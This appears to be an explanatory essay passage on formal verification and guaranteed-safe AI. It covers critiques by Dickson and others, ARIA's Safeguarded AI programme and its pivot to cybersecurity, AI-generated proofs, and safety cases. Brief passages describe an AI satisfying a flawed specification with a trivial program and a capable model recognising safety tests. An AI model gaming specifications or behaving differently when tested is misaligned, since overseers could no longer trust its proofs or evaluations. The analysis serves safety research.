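Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. The simulation would also need a starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that such proposals would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The objection is older than the current proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI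 safe without assuming an infeasible amount of computing power.

A reader of Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. One of their near-term examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no model of the body. This answers Dickson's objection for known pathogens. But their paper also proposes a system that would keep the risk from any given sequence below a set limit, and his criticism still applies to that proposal.

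Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, and a proof can then cover all of them, just as a robust controller copes with any wind up to a given strength. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error rate of one in a million and 100,000 steps, that is about 90%. This guarantee still requires someone to establish the error rate, which nobody knows how to do for human behaviour.

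The boldest reply from advocates of safety proofs is that an AI system can threaten humanity only if its complicated plans work, which requires a world predictable enough to model. Control theory suggests a weakness in this argument, because feedback can keep an oven near its target temperature even when the model of its heating element is wrong. An AI system could likewise do harm without an accurate model by trying something, watching the result and adjusting. A verifier would have to account for every course of action the system might take, even though the system needs only one that works.

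Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, as control theorists do to critics of their own proofs, that a model at least makes its assumptions explicit. A model with explicit assumptions can still be inaccurate.

### Defining harm

A specification for a chatbot would have to define harmful advice, and whether advice does harm depends on who receives it. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads people when somebody posts it out of context. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which an AI system gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can read. They prove that helping the defender this way involves a fundamental trade-off. For instance, an explanation of a software flaw helps the owner repair it and a thief exploit it, so the text alone does not determine whether the explanation is harmful.

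Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the definition from human judgements does not solve the problem, because the data usually fit many definitions and nobody can read the one the network has learned.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main defence is that rival methods also need a definition of safety. Safe RLHF, for example, trained its chatbot against a learned and imperfect measure of harm. They add that specifying the behaviour of a whole machine is sometimes easier than specifying that of its parts. One can formally define a collision between a car and a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define which camera images contain a pedestrian.

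These replies work well when harm is a physical event or a breach of a computer's access rules, but they do not help much with manipulation or misinformation.

### The share of the risk that a proof covers

Dickson's next example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in its landing software would not make it fail, but their proof did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

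That would still have saved one mission in ten, and proofs can cover a much larger share of the risk in computer security. In a programme called HACMS, the US defence research agency DARPA had attackers try to break into machines with formally verified software, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and the verified components withstood the attacks.

Even a perfect proof helps only if it describes the system being used. Someone talking to a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it runs the model described in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on hardware that checks proofs and reveals tampering, but inspectors would then have to examine the hardware. Dickson expects this to require continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

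In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue that some guarantees are impossible in principle. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume it is safe, and as an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three. These definitions are strict, and a system that sometimes declines to answer could be safe and still very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept such refusals, since their verifier has to approve every output. Refusing reduces capability, however, and Hatfield-Dodds objects that systems restricted to verified tools could not compete with general ones.

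### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

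ARIA has since changed the programme substantially by cancelling its plan to fund a machine learning team, which would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027 on AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to him than when the programme began, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the team to the tools.

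ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Existing projects continued, including one on medicine supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their work. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 describes timely international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely than before and makes society's resilience the new priority. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to verify security-critical components or to attack them. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and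 water systems.

ARIA's stated reasons for changing course were the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, not a failure of proofs. The new focus on cybersecurity also avoids the strongest objections, because the rules of a computer are known exactly and "nobody gets in without valid credentials" is easy to specify. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Success in cybersecurity would not show that the method works for people, economies or epidemics.

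### When proofs become cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon take over finding proofs. They cited a 2020 system that proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection and a 2022 system that proved 82.6%. They were right, since AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with this step, but he objected that modelling and specification were harder and that there was much less evidence AI would help with those.

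Ammann's plan largely matches this view of where the difficulty now lies. As AI systems produce more and longer proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. An AI system might prove in minutes that a very complicated controller keeps a car away from a wall if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², but somebody still has to measure whether the brakes deliver that much.

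A specification can also be wrong in ways that a proof conceals. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could supply a valid proof that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple notes that cheating is harder for an AI system that must prove its code correct in every case than for one that only has to pass tests. That is true for a given specification, but a more capable system is also more likely to find whatever the specification leaves out.

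No prover can prove a false statement. Today's language models sometimes give harmful answers, so it is impossible to prove that they never do. Making proofs easier to produce helps most with systems that people design to be provable. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the verified operating-system core seL4, one of the components tested in HACMS, as the result of "gargantuan effort". If AI can do such work quickly, engineers can verify much more software. Control theorists could also benefit, because a Lyapunov function is usually hard to find but much easier to check.

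AI may also help with the specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise a draft or construct situations in which two drafts conflict, so that people can see what they are choosing between. For the sorting program, one such situation would be enough to expose the error. But if AI systems write the specification, the proof and the explanation, people depend on the systems they wanted to check. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions, noting that how much AI can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

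### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a developer can combine proofs with tests in it. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for a safety case, and accept empirical evidence, theoretical evidence or both as its basis. Their disagreement with AI companies is therefore about how much theory the case must contain.

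Suppose engineers have proved that a car will not hit the wall if its brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² and its distance sensor is accurate to within a metre. They test the brakes and the sensor 30,000 times each in realistic conditions, without a failure. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident for each that it fails at most once in 10,000 approaches. They can therefore be at least 90% confident that the car hits the wall at most twice in 10,000 approaches, even if the two failures tend to occur together.

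Driving at the wall 15,000 times without a collision would support the same figure with fewer trials and slightly more confidence. But the engineers would have to repeat those drives after every software change, whereas the brake and sensor tests remain valid as long as the new software comes with a new proof. AI has made that proof easier to produce. However, relying on it requires the engineers to assume that the proof's model leaves out nothing else that could cause a collision.

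In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer might use capability tests to argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Once the model becomes capable enough, that argument fails, and the developer may have to show that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. This is much harder to show with tests, because the model may recognise them.

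The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the fleet, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

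An AI company that writes its own safety case has the same incentive to find its product safe, as well as a commercial reason to finish quickly. Leveson proposes having people look for ways the system could be unsafe. The EU's code of practice partly does this by requiring independent evaluators in most cases.
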